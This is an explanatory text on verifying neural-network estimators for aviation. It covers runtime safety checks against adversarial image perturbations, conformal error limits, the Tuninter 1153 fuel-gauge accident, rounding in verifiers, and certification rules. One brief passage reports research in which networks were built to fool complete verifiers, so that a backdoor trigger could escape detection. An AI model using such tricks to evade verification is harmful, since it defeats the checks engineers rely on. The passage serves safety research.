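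At each step, the program receives an image that may have been altered. Each pixel value in the original image must be within ε of the received value. A fast verifier called CROWN calculates the lowest and highest estimates that any image within these limits could produce. The program then widens this range by an error margin, because the estimate can be wrong even for an unaltered image. For example, if the estimated position ranges from 6.2 to 7.4 m and the margin is 1 m, the true position lies between 5.2 and 8.4 m.

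The program also needs a safety margin for every state, which it calculates in advance by the Hamilton-Jacobi method. This version assumes the best possible steering instead of a fixed rule, so a state counts as safe if some steering can keep the aircraft on the runway. If the planned steering leads to a safe state from every state in the range, the program keeps it. Otherwise, it chooses the steering with the best worst-case outcome over the range.

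Rober and colleagues prove that an aircraft that starts in a safe state stays in one, under two assumptions. First, near the boundary of the safe states, the same steering direction must help in every state the range might contain. Second, the range must be small enough for this to apply. If the range were so large that the aircraft could be near either edge of the runway, a right turn that would keep it on the runway at the left edge could take it off at the right edge. The program has to check the size of the range during operation because the effect of ε on the estimate varies from image to image.

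In the taxi experiment, ε was 0.021, or about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary greyscale image. An attack of this size made the unprotected aircraft leave the runway. With GUARDIAN, the aircraft started from the same point and stayed within the 10 m limit. For a few metres, the range of possible positions extended beyond the edge, and the program commanded a full right turn of 12 degrees. Rober and colleagues then simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the calculated ranges, and all stayed on the runway. Each step took 0.032 seconds on an ordinary processor, about a third of the 0.1 seconds available.

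The attack changes each pixel by at most 0.021, so the typical pixel error it causes is no larger than that. Akinwande and colleagues' best learned image model for TaxiNet differed from the simulator by more, if they used the same brightness scale. The model's errors are not chosen to mislead the estimator, so they should usually do less harm than an attack of equal size, but they are too large to dismiss without a separate argument.

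GUARDIAN's range can vary widely with the state. In another experiment, a vehicle estimated its position and velocity from its distances to four landmarks. When most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, the distances gave little information about movement at right angles to it. The ranges were wider in areas that the landmarks covered poorly, and GUARDIAN intervened more there.

### The margin that GUARDIAN assumes

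Rober and colleagues assume, without proof, that the estimator's error on unaltered images has a known limit. Engineers can determine this error margin in a calibration stage after training. The calculations that GUARDIAN's verifier makes during operation guarantee only robustness.

A network that always placed the aircraft on the centreline would be as robust as the gauge stuck at half full, but its correct margin would be 10 m. With a margin of 1 m, GUARDIAN would treat an aircraft at the edge as if it were near the middle.

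A verified bound calculated with the generator could serve as the margin, and it would hold for every image the generator can produce. GUARDIAN would then also protect against small changes to those images. Engineers who do not trust a generator can instead take the margin from recorded errors.

### Error limits from recorded runs

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for choosing such limits. Suppose an engineer records 99 errors and sorts them by size. If a new error comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It is therefore no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error with a probability of at least 95 per cent. In general, with N recorded errors and an accepted failure probability α, the limit is the error in place

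(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Conformal prediction requires no model of the camera and no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Zakrzewski uses similar reasoning to draw conclusions from random tests that produce no failures, but those tests check a limit chosen in advance, while conformal prediction calculates the limit from the data.

Neighbouring images in a run resemble each other, so the errors within that run are not exchangeable. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the largest error from each run. It also divides the states into regions and sets a separate error limit for each, because an estimator may be accurate in most regions and poor in a few.

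The regions have to share the permitted failure probability. With three regions and a total of 5 per cent, each could receive 1.67 per cent. If 1,500 recorded runs pass through a region, its error limit is the 1,476th value when each run's largest error there is ranked from smallest to largest. The chance that a new run exceeds the limit in at least one region is at most the sum of the three probabilities, which is 5 per cent.

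A reachability calculation then covers every path the system could take with errors inside these limits. If none of the paths is unsafe, a new run is safe with at least 95 per cent probability. This figure applies to the whole run, unlike the 0.9968 in the Hamilton-Jacobi study, which applies to individual errors.

Geng and colleagues tested Mountain Car, among other examples, but not TaxiNet. In Mountain Car, a simulated car has to build up speed to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from an image. The team used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the limits and 2,000 to test them. With seven regions, 95.2 per cent of the test runs stayed within the limits. The calculated sets of possible positions were about a fifth smaller in total than with the best version of an older method, which sets limits by time instead of by state. But the calculation took 256 hours instead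 of 48.

The other example is a model racing car that takes a corner using LiDAR. Its errors were largest near the corner. Geng and colleagues used nine regions and showed with 95 per cent confidence that the car stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls, compared with 19.99 cm for the older method.

A confidence of 95 per cent is low for an aircraft, since it allows one run in twenty to exceed the limits. Higher confidence requires more data. The limit's place in the sorted list of errors cannot be higher than N, the number of runs, so a failure probability of α needs at least 1/α − 1 runs. Zakrzewski's figure of 10⁻⁹ would require about a billion complete runs, and the limit would be the largest error in all of them.

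### When conditions change

The statistical guarantee holds only if new runs come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. Geng and colleagues trained the Mountain Car network on clear images, then blurred the images in the calibration and test runs. The limits remained valid because the calibration runs contained the blur. The method can therefore handle a network that works badly in new conditions, if engineers calibrate with runs from those conditions.

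The verification does not show what happens if conditions change after calibration. If engineers calibrated TaxiNet on clear days and the aircraft then taxied in fog, the errors could exceed the limits in most runs, but the limits and the calculated paths would stay the same. The engineers would need new runs in fog, or some way to detect fog and stop relying on the estimate.

Changing the steering can have the same effect, even in unchanged weather, because it takes the aircraft to different positions and headings. Adding GUARDIAN after calibration would be such a change. Its override acts mainly near the runway's edges, where the original runs may contain few images. Engineers could set the margin from the original runs, then record new runs with GUARDIAN on to check that the margin still holds.

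## When the proof holds and the gauge is wrong

On 6 August 2005, Tuninter flight 1153, an ATR 72 flying from Bari to the Tunisian island of Djerba, ran out of fuel over the Mediterranean while its fuel gauge still showed 1,800 kg. Both engines stopped, and the pilots ditched the aircraft off the north coast of Sicily. Of the 39 people on board, 16 died.

The airline had fitted a fuel indicator made for the ATR 42, a smaller aircraft, so the indicator converted the probe signals as if they came from an ATR 42's tanks. A proof that the indicator was accurate for an ATR 42 would still have been valid throughout the flight. The indicator contained no neural network, but a network trained for the wrong tank would fail in the same way.

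### The wrong conversion

ANSV, the Italian air accident investigation agency, explains the mechanism in its *Safety Recommendation* (2005), issued a month after the accident. The indicator converts the capacitance of the probes in each wing tank into a mass, using a conversion that depends on the tank's shape and size and the number of probes. Sellem's *Fuel Quantity Indication System and Fuel Policy*, a guide from the aircraft's manufacturer, lists six probes per wing tank for the ATR 72 and five for the ATR 42. The two indicators have the same dimensions and connections. The only visible difference is a small printed number, the maximum fuel per tank, which is 2,500 kg for the ATR 72 and 2,250 kg for the ATR 42.

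The manufacturer's conversions are straight lines. If C is the total capacitance of the probes in one tank, the mass in kilograms is

ATR 72: m = 18C − 2,610

ATR 42: m = 23.4C − 2,433.6

An empty ATR 72 tank has C = 145, which the ATR 42 formula converts to 959 kg. Eliminating C gives the mass that the wrong indicator shows when the tank really holds m:

shown = 1.3m + 959

ANSV also put fuel into an ATR 72 and read both indicators. The ATR 42 indicator showed a total of 1,807 kg with empty tanks, 2,750 kg with 600 kg on board, and 4,650 kg with 2,020 kg on board. The formula, doubled for two tanks, comes within about 110 kg of each reading.

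### The missed checks

*False Positive* (Lacagnina, 2009) summarises ANSV's final report. On the day before the accident, the captain noted that 790 kg of fuel remained and that parts of the gauge's display had failed. A technician searched the airline's parts database for a replacement. The right indicators were in stock, but his search missed them because the database listed their part numbers without dashes. The database also wrongly listed an ATR 42 indicator as suitable for both aircraft.

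After the replacement, the gauge showed 3,100 kg. The procedure required only a check that the display lit up properly, not a comparison with the *dripsticks*, manual gauges that a mechanic reads from under the wing.

| Moment | Fuel shown | Fuel on board |
|---|---|---|
| After the replacement | 3,100 kg | 790 kg |
| After refuelling in Tunis | 3,800 kg | 1,255 kg |
| On landing in Bari | 2,300 kg | 305 kg |
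| After refuelling in Bari | 2,700 kg | 570 kg |
| When the engines stopped | 1,800 kg | 0 kg |

The captain noticed that no fuel slip accounted for the rise from 790 to 3,100 kg. The dispatcher told him that another crew had probably kept the slip, and he agreed to leave without it. Nobody then noticed that adding 465 kg of fuel in Tunis raised the displayed quantity by 700 kg, or that adding 265 kg in Bari raised it by 400 kg.

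The low-fuel warning came on when the indicator calculated less than 160 kg in a tank, according to ANSV's *Raccomandazione di sicurezza* (2005), a second recommendation from December of that year. This indicator showed about 900 kg for an empty tank, so the warning could never come on. ANSV recommended making such warnings independent of the gauge.

### What a verified bound takes for granted

A verified bound applies to a real gauge only if the forward model matches the tank, the noise stays within N, the sensors work, the state lies in X, and the onboard code computes the function the verifier analysed. The proof doesn't establish any of these conditions, so each needs its own evidence.

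The proof assumes that the simulation model matches the real tank. Zakrzewski warns that if the model is inaccurate, "then the neural net will be inaccurate as well". The same model supplies the training examples and the true values in the proof, so an error in it affects both equally. For example, if the model has a fuel surface of 2 m² but the real tank has 1.8 m², a network that matches the model exactly will show 1,600 kg when the fuel is 1 m deep. The real tank holds only 1,440 kg, so the gauge reads 160 kg too high, even though its verified error is zero.

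A wider noise box can cover small differences between the model and the tank, but the difference on flight 1153 was too large. The capacitance of an empty ATR 72 tank is 41 units higher than that of an empty ATR 42 tank, which is 43 per cent of the ATR 42's range from empty to full. If the noise box allowed errors of 41 units either way, the accuracy limit would be about 959 kg per tank, and no gauge could have a useful bound.

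The best evidence for the model comes from putting known amounts of fuel into the real tank and reading the gauge, as the investigators did after the accident. On the ground, this test covers only a few attitudes. Sellem gives the ATR gauges' accuracy for pitch between −3 and +1 degrees and roll within 2 degrees, and says it gets worse outside those limits. For steeper attitudes, an engineer has to tilt a tank on a test rig or rely on the computer model. Conditions in flight can also differ from the model because the fuel sloshes or because quantities that the 2022 proof held fixed change.

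Someone also has to check that the aircraft carries the right gauge. EASA's *Component Configuration Control* (2010), a bulletin from the European aviation regulator, cites the Tuninter accident in connection with mismatches between manufacturers' data and airlines' parts systems. Software makes this mix-up easier. The network that Sidrane and colleagues verified takes twelve numbers and returns one, whichever tank the numbers come from. Loading the wrong weights file would produce no error message unless the program compared an identifier in the file with one on the aircraft.

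**The noise stays in its set and the sensors work.** Mathematically, a failed sensor is one with a noise value outside N, but the two premises need different evidence. An engineer can measure ordinary noise by recording many readings from a tank with known contents, ideally with the engines running. Faults are rare, so these recordings may contain none. Sellem lists several faults that can make an ATR gauge read wrongly, including a bad probe, a damaged cable shield, a faulty temperature sensor and water in the fuel.

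Even testing a sensor may not settle whether it works. Sellem's *In Service Feedback* describes another ATR 72, which ran out of fuel in Brazil in 2019. Its left engine stopped during the approach and its right after landing. The gauge showed 410 kg of fuel, but the magnetic level indicators under the wings showed zero. Four days later, a test on the aircraft found one probe in each wing out of tolerance. The probe manufacturer tested the removed parts in 2021 and found dirt, scratches and oxidation but no abnormal measurements.

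**The state lies in the domain.** Flight records can show how often an aircraft exceeds the attitudes and accelerations in X. During a flight, the gauge can detect this only from sensor readings, which may be wrong.

For a network that replaces a lookup table, Zakrzewski suggests moving any input outside the table's range to a nearby point inside it, as table software already does. This keeps the output within its proven range but does not limit the error. If a proof covers roll up to 5 degrees and the aircraft rolls to 8, the gauge would use 5 in its calculation. For a sensor 2 m out along the wing, the calculated height would be wrong by about 10 cm. With a fuel surface of 2 m², a 10 cm error in the fuel level would make the fuel reading wrong by 160 kg.

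The remaining premise is that the code computes the verified function. A wrong unit conversion or a damaged file can make this false. A checksum can confirm that the weights on board are the verified ones, and running the same readings through the verified network and the deployed code can expose a programming mistake. Rounding errors are subtler, and a few test readings may not reveal them.

### Checking the estimate against the readings

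A running gauge can test some of these premises by passing its estimate back through the forward model. If the network estimates the whole state, the gauge computes the noise-free readings that state would produce and compares them with the actual readings. The permitted difference has to allow for sensor noise and the network's error.

If the network estimates only the mass ẑ, the program can instead search for a state that explains the readings. With a verified bound B, it looks for any x in X and ν in N such that

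f(x, ν) = y and |z − ẑ| ≤ B

When all the premises hold, the true state and noise satisfy both conditions, so a complete search will find a solution and never raise a false alarm. If it finds none, at least one premise has failed. The search takes longer than running the network, but a fuel gauge doesn't need a new check every millisecond.

The check needs more readings than it takes to determine the state. For example, suppose two sensors in a level tank measure the same fuel height, and each should be accurate to within 5 mm. If they read 500 and 530 mm, no height is consistent with both, and the program raises an alarm. If both read 30 mm too high, they agree and the check passes, but in a tank with a surface area of 2 m², the gauge overstates the fuel by 48 kg.

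The check would also have passed on flight 1153, because the ATR indicator adds the probe signals into one total per tank, and each total matched a possible fuel level in an ATR 42. A gauge that processed each probe separately could have compared the signals with one another. Yang and Rinard's check on camera images has the same weakness, because an image of a larger road can match one that the specification allows.

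*Range checks* are a simpler method, in which the program rejects readings or estimates outside fixed limits, such as a negative mass or more fuel than the tanks can hold. It can also reject changes that are too fast, or a lasting rise in fuel during flight. These checks catch a disconnected wire, but they would accept a false reading of 3,100 kg, because that is an ordinary amount of fuel for an ATR 72. A low-fuel warning that uses the gauge's own estimate is also a range check, and it fails whenever the gauge reads too high.

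### Fuel used and fuel added

Flow meters in the engine supply lines give a separate total of the fuel used. Sellem tells crews to subtract this total from the starting quantity after landing, compare the result with the gauge, and contact maintenance if the two differ by more than 3 per cent of full scale. For both tanks of an ATR 72, that is 150 kg.

This later guidance would have exposed the error in Bari. The display had shown 3,800 kg at the start, and the aircraft had burned about 950 kg, so 2,850 kg should have remained. The gauge showed 2,300 kg, which was 550 kg less.

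The same 3 per cent limit applies to refuelling, where crews compare the fuel delivered with the amount they planned to add. The difference in Tunis was 235 kg, which is over the limit, but the difference in Bari was 135 kg, which would have passed.

Both comparisons use changes in the gauge reading, so they cannot detect a constant error. Suppose that a gauge shows

a·m + b

when the tanks hold m. Adding 500 kg of fuel raises the display by 500a, whatever b is. The checks could have revealed the Tuninter error only because the wrong indicator also had the wrong slope a. If it had read exactly 1,800 kg too high at every fuel level, each refuelling and each flight would have changed the display by the right amount.

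The aircraft in Brazil came close to this case. Its gauge had shown 410 kg when the tanks held no usable fuel. Two days after the incident, the aircraft took on 1,935 kg of fuel, and the gauge then showed 2,390 kg. Assuming that it still showed 410 kg before refuelling, the reading rose by 1,980 kg, only 45 kg more than the delivery, so a refuelling check would have passed.

The error had not shown up in the logbook either. The entry before the incident flight was 2,022 kg, exactly the previous 2,800 kg minus the 778 kg burned. That figure was probably calculated by subtraction, not taken from a new reading, so any error in the 2,800 kg carried over.

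A separate level sensor can catch a constant gauge error because it detects whether fuel is present at a particular place. On some ATR aircraft, the low-fuel warning also comes on when the *feeder tank*, a compartment that supplies the engine, is no longer full. But the feeder tank would still be full when the main tank was half full, so a gauge that overstated the fuel by 500 kg would trigger no warning at that point. The crew could choose a route that was too long and learn of the error only when little fuel remained.

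The crew also has to interpret the result correctly. In 2014, the fuel indicator on an Air France Airbus A319 failed intermittently. FlightGlobal reported that one crew compared the gauge with the fuel used and calculated a difference of 20 kg, when the correct figure was 880 kg. According to *Incident to the Airbus A319 registered F-GRHT operated by Air France*, a summary by the French investigation agency BEA, the low-fuel warning came on during the incident flight. The pilots knew about the gauge fault and thought the warning was another symptom of it. The left engine then ran out of fuel during the descent.

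### Arithmetic on paper and on board

Verifiers usually ignore the device's rounding, which can change a result completely. Many devices use single precision, which stores a number with 24 binary digits. The number 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, fits this format, but the next whole number does not and rounds back down. In single precision, therefore,

(1 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 = 0

but

1 + (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) = 1

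The two formulas are mathematically equal, but a network containing such a sum could give different estimates on two devices that add the terms in different orders.

Jia and Rinard were one of two groups that exploited rounding errors in 2021. They started with an already trained image classifier and a verifier that was complete in theory. For some images, the verifier reported that no small change could alter the label, but they found such a change that did when the network ran in floating-point arithmetic. This is more worrying for honest engineers than an attack that requires a specially designed network.

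Zombori and co-authors designed networks for which a complete verifier calculated a robustness radically different from their actual robustness. The same trick could keep the verifier from detecting a *backdoor*, a trigger that changes the network's answer. Tiny changes to the weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected others to be possible.

For an ordinary fuel gauge, one can estimate how much rounding matters. In single precision, each operation changes its result by at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its size. The layers of the fuel network that Sidrane and colleagues verified form sums over 12, 64, 32 and 12 inputs. Let S be the output, in kilograms, after replacing every input, weight and constant with its absolute value, so that nothing cancels. Standard error analysis then limits the total rounding error to about

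7 × 10⁻⁶ · S

For a 2,000 kg tank, an S of 20,000 kg would give a rounding error of at most about 0.15 kg, which an engineer could account for by adding it to the verified bound. For the rounding error to reach 150 kg, S would have to be about 20 million kg, ten thousand times the tank's capacity. Such a network would contain very large terms that almost cancel, and calculating S would reveal them.

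### Rounding inside the solver

The solver that produces the bound rounds numbers too. Mixed-integer solvers typically accept small violations of the constraints, and may treat a binary variable of 0.00001 as zero. With the ReLU constraint t ≤ u·b, a unit that should be off could then output 0.01 if u is 1,000, or 100 if u is 10 million. This is another reason to calculate tight limits for each ReLU.

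These violations add cases to the solver's search, which by itself can only loosen an upper bound. A rounding error in the opposite direction is more dangerous because the solver may discard the branch containing the true worst case if it calculates too low an upper bound for that branch.

The user can also report the wrong number. A solver often stops once the largest error it has found is close enough to the upper bound it has proved. If those figures are 300.00 and 300.03 kg, the verified bound is 300.03 kg.

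### Three ways to close the gap

*Sound rounding* accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations by rounding the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues call this *theoretical soundness* and distinguish it from *practical soundness*, which requires the interval to contain whatever the device outputs. For the sum above, a theoretically sound verifier could return an interval that contains only 1, while the device outputs 0. They prove that interval analysis and its variants do not provide practical soundness, and argue that achieving it takes significantly more computation.

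A *checkable proof* removes the need to trust the solver. The solver records how it split the problem and why each branch cannot exceed the bound. A much simpler program then checks the record using exact fractions. The dual bounds described earlier suit this because they are valid however the solver found them.

A proof may need little checking. To prove that the output of the earlier network, ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), never exceeds 3/2 for s between −1 and 3, the solver supplies the line ¾(s + 1) for the first unit and ¾(s − 1) for the second. The checker confirms that the first line is never below its unit by comparing them at s = −1 and s = 3, which is enough because the unit's graph bends upwards. The second line is never above its unit because its slope is between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second line from the first gives exactly 3/2. A real proof may have millions of such steps, but each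 is simple. However, a checked proof about exact numbers does not cover the device's rounding.

To verify the deployed arithmetic, the developer first fixes the precision and order of the operations so that the device always computes the same function. The verifier must then account for the rounding at each step, either exactly or as an error with a proven limit. If a software update or a new processor changes the order, the proof no longer applies unless the limit covers every order.

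Part of this is easier on devices that calculate with whole numbers, because whole-number sums are exact in any order unless they become too large to store. But these devices round signals more coarsely, which can matter far more than rounding in single precision. With 8 bits for a 2,000 kg scale, adjacent levels are about 8 kg apart, so a bound for the unrounded network may be too low for the device. The verifier therefore has to treat each rounded signal as a step function, and every level within the signal's range adds a case to the search. The binarised network that Yang and Rinard verified so quickly has only two levels per hidden unit.

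## What aviation rules ask for, and how far a verified bound goes

Before a gauge can be used in flight, it must satisfy rules on what it displays and on how often its failure may endanger the aircraft, even if it already has a proof that covers rounding on the device.

### Zero must mean no usable fuel

In the United States, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1337* requires large aeroplanes to have an indicator that shows the crew how much usable fuel each tank holds during flight. In level flight, the indicator must read zero when only unusable fuel is left, which is the fuel that remains when the tank can no longer supply the engine reliably. The European rule for large helicopters, EASA's *CS 29.1337*, is worded almost identically. If a tank's unusable fuel exceeds one gallon or 5 per cent of its capacity, whichever is greater, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1553* requires a red arc on the fuel quantity indicator, starting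 at the zero mark.

These rules set no percentage accuracy for a half-full tank. Their zero requirement can conflict with minimising the worst-case error. In the earlier tank, whose only pressure sensor sits 0.1 m above the floor, the gauge with the smallest worst-case error shows 80 kg when the tank is empty. The rule forbids this reading if nearly all of the fuel below the sensor is usable.

A verifier can check the zero requirement directly. It fixes the fuel mass at the unusable quantity and the attitude at level, lets the air pressure and noise vary, and finds the largest and smallest readings. The indicator on Tuninter flight 1153 showed about 1,800 kg with empty tanks. It would have failed this check with a model of the ATR 72's tanks but passed with a model of the ATR 42's.

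Sellem's guide for ATR crews gives one published maintenance threshold for gauge accuracy at other fuel levels. Crews report a gauge that differs from the calculated fuel by more than 3 per cent of full scale, or 60 kg on a 2,000 kg tank. If the error percentages for the network that Sidrane and colleagues verified refer to a full tank, its worst error of about 15 per cent is 300 kg, five times the threshold, and the errors of 5 to 10 per cent in most of its cells also exceed the threshold.

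This comparison is rough because the ATR threshold applies to ordinary readings on the ground, while the verified error covers every attitude in the domain and the worst noise in the box. A gauge with a worst-case error of 15 per cent could therefore pass the 3 per cent check after every flight.

### Failures and their permitted rates

A second rule, 14 CFR 25.1309, covers aircraft systems in general. CS 25.1309 is its European counterpart. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised its version in a final rule that the Federal Register (2024) published in August of that year. The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), confirms that the rule applies to fuel systems. It ranks *failure conditions* by their effect and gives a permitted rate for each class:

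| Class | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The guidance does not assign a class to a fuel gauge that reads too high, so the manufacturer has to work out the consequences for each aircraft. A reading 20 kg too high on a full tank would hardly matter, but an error that lets both engines stop over the sea could be catastrophic.

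A catastrophic condition must also not result from any single failure. If a false reading alone could bring down the aircraft, a very low probability would not normally be enough, and the design would need a second safeguard. Suppose the gauge gives a dangerously high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, and an independent low-fuel warning is out of order one ten-thousandth of the time. The two coincide about once in a billion hours:

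10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹

This multiplication requires independence. On flight 1153, the warning used the gauge's own figure, so the false reading disabled it.

The rule also determines how large the set of states X must be. Equipment must work throughout the aircraft's normal operating envelope, including any changes to it for abnormal and emergency procedures. The FAA also tells manufacturers to consider vibration, acceleration and contaminated fluids. The 2022 proof covers only a total acceleration of 10 m/s² and one fuel density, so it would have to be extended to a larger domain before the bound could support an application for approval.

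A design that meets the calculated rates provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence", according to the FAA. The manufacturer also has to consider errors in requirements, design and maintenance, which rarely have a measurable rate. A badly trained network is a design error, but the noise in its readings is random, so one can calculate how often a reading falls outside the conditions of the proof.

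### From a noise box to an hourly rate

The largest noise box for the fuel gauge limits each of the twelve noise values to three standard deviations, and the proof does not cover 3.19 per cent of readings. At one reading a second, that is about 115 readings an hour.

To find a box that is large enough, let q be the probability that one noise value exceeds its limit in either direction. With twelve noise values and R readings an hour, the probability that any value exceeds its limit during the hour is at most

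12 · R · q

This holds even if successive errors are related, because the probability that at least one event occurs never exceeds the sum of the individual probabilities. For R = 3,600 and a target of 10⁻⁹, q must be at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. A normal distribution then gives the required limit:

| Target | Limit on each noise value |
|---|---|
| 3.19% of readings outside the box | 3 standard deviations |
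| 10⁻⁹ per reading | 6.5 standard deviations |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour, one reading a second | 7.6 standard deviations |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour, ten readings a second | 7.9 standard deviations |

A normal distribution falls off so steeply that widening the box from 6.5 to 7.6 standard deviations reduces the permitted probability by a factor of 3,600. But a wider box can raise the error bound. In the earlier example, where an error of one standard deviation in any reading changes the estimate by 1 kg, the noise at the worst corner would change it by about 92 kg instead of 36 kg.

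The larger problem is that nobody can confirm such small probabilities by measurement. A value beyond 7.6 standard deviations should occur about once in 43 trillion readings, or once in 1.4 million years at one reading a second. Even very rare glitches could make such values far more common. If one noise value in a million came from a brief electrical disturbance and had ten times the usual standard deviation, twelve sensors taking one reading a second would produce a value outside the box about once in 52 hours. The table's 10⁻⁹ per hour would then be too low by a factor of about 19 million.

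### Many readings instead of a wider box

A one-second gauge error does not make an aircraft run out of fuel, so the gauge could display the median of its last 25 estimates, and the verification could keep the smaller box. If at least 13 of those estimates are within the verified bound, the median is too, apart from the few kilograms of fuel burned while the estimates were collected.

For the median to be unproved, at least 13 of the 25 readings must fall outside the box. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, the probability of this is

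sum over k from 13 to 25 of C(25, k) · 0.0319ᵏ · 0.9681²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹³

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k readings out of 25. With 3,600 medians an hour, the total is at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target with limits of only three standard deviations. A rare glitch that lasts one reading would hardly affect the result.

A median carries past errors over, which Sidrane and colleagues wanted to avoid, but only for up to 25 seconds. A lasting error is a bigger problem. If a sensor drifts by four standard deviations, about 21 of the 25 readings will typically fall outside the box, and the proof no longer covers the median. The median would therefore help only against noise that varies quickly, and checks for faulty sensors remain necessary.

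### What zero failures in a simulator can show

Zakrzewski's random tests are another way to arrive at a failure rate. His formula requires about 2.1 × 10¹⁰ tests without a failure to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per reading, with a chance of at most 10⁻⁹ that a worse network would pass. If the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour instead, and the network takes one reading a second, the target is 3,600 times as strict and requires about 7.5 × 10¹³ tests. These would take 43 days at his higher speed of 20 million tests a second, or 2.4 years at one million a second.

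Real flights could not supply this evidence. Sidrane and colleagues cite an argument by Koopman and Wagner that confirming a failure rate of one in 10⁹ hours takes at least 10⁹ hours of testing, or more than 100,000 years. The tests therefore have to run in a simulator, with states and noise drawn from an assumed distribution.

Sidrane and colleagues say the claim of safety "fall[s] apart" if that distribution is even slightly wrong, which is too pessimistic in some cases. If no state occurs more than twice as often in flight as in the simulator, and the noise is the same, the true failure probability is at most twice the simulated one. A small error in the noise distribution can have a larger effect, because it can make extreme values much more frequent. If the real standard deviation is 10 per cent larger than assumed, values beyond 7.6 assumed standard deviations occur about 170 times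 as often.

The noise box has the same sensitivity. Sidrane and colleagues point out that, unlike with sampling, they know "with certainty" what share of the noise the box covers, but this certainty depends on the noise model. The advantage of a verified bound is that it holds for every state in X, however rarely the aircraft visits it. Random tests, however, can include noise of any size.

### A separate bound for over-reading

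A fuel gauge that reads 200 kg too high may let the crew fly past the last suitable airport, whereas one that reads 200 kg too low may cause an unnecessary fuel stop. Sidrane and colleagues maximise the absolute error, |m − m̂|, which does not distinguish between the two. Their worst error of 15 per cent could therefore be an under-reading in every case, or it could be a potentially dangerous over-reading.

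Over-reading and under-reading are easy to bound separately. The solver maximises m̂ − m for over-reading and m − m̂ for under-reading, and neither problem needs the binary variable that recorded the sign of the error. In the earlier example of a sensor that measures a square, the two worst errors were 0.55 and 0.283, and the bound on absolute error gave only the larger.

A crew would benefit even more from a bound that depends on the displayed value d. The solver can calculate the smallest mass that could lie behind that display:

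m_safe(d) = minimum of m over all x in X and ν in N such that NN(f(x, ν)) = d

An overapproximation of f can only lower this minimum, so the result remains safe. In the earlier example, the tank widens from 2 m² to 6 m² and the height sensor is accurate to 5 mm. The best possible gauge can over-read by 8 kg low in the tank and by 24 kg higher up. A crew with only the single bound of 24 kg would have to subtract it even when little fuel remained, whereas with m_safe they would subtract only 8 kg.

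One could also design the gauge so that it never reads too high. For each reading y, it must then show at most z_min(y), the smallest mass consistent with y. If the true mass were z_max(y), the gauge would read too low by the full difference between the two, which can be as much as twice the accuracy limit. At low fuel levels in the example tank, the error could reach 16 kg, instead of 8 kg in either direction. The aircraft would sometimes carry fuel that the crew could not count on, but within the conditions of the proof, the gauge would never overstate the aircraft's range.

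### ForMuLA: estimating the life left in a bearing

In April 2023, EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a joint study of whether proofs about neural networks could support certification. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the test case, a network that estimates the *remaining useful life* of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. As with the quantity a fuel gauge shows, no sensor measures remaining life directly. But the estimate goes to maintenance staff on the ground rather than the crew, so a wrong value can cause less immediate harm than a wrong fuel reading.

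The estimator is a convolutional network, and Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, published its models, properties and test data so that others could try their verifiers on it. The main properties were stability and monotonicity. *Stability* is what most of the verification literature calls robustness:

|NN(y′) − NN(y)| ≤ δ for every y′ in a small box around y

A *condition indicator* is a number that tracks wear. *Monotonicity* here means that when the whole sequence of indicator values over a window of time changes, the predicted life must change in the right direction.

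Engineers want both properties to hold for all possible inputs. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced each global property with local ones around the points of the test set. They first checked these with *abstract interpretation*, which calculates a range that contains every possible output for the inputs in a box. This can prove a property, but the range may be too loose to decide it. They then used simulation-based falsification to search for an actual violation. If the two steps produce neither a proof nor a violation, the property remains undecided.

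The local proofs leave gaps between the test points, just as the boxes around recorded fuel injections leave gaps between the recordings. Kirov and colleagues left an analytical bound on the resulting error to future work.

The properties also don't show that the estimate is correct. The wrong indicator on flight 1153 would have passed similar tests, because a small change in fuel changed its display only slightly and more fuel always gave a higher reading. A verified error bound limits how wrong the estimate can be, and it also implies a limited form of stability. If every estimate is within B of the true value, estimates from two noisy readings of the same state can differ by at most 2B.

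EASA concluded that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for several of its certification objectives. The study used statistical methods to check data quality. It did not recommend a particular tool, and found that the tools needed to become more scalable and more widely applicable. The 2026 competition results for the Collins networks show that the tools have since improved on this problem.

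### Why ordinary software evidence falls short

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, bases confidence on how engineers specify, write and test the code. Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace explains in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) why some of the standard's methods fail for neural networks.

One aviation requirement is *structural coverage*, which measures how much of the code the tests have run. In ordinary software, a line that no test reaches may hide an unwanted function. A network's code consists mainly of the same multiplications and additions repeated for every unit, so a few inputs can run nearly all of it. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence of how the network behaves on inputs between those tested.

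*Traceability* links each piece of code to the requirement that explains it. The fuel gauge network's requirement applies to all 3,321 of its weights and constants together, so it doesn't explain why one of them is 0.31 and not 0.29.

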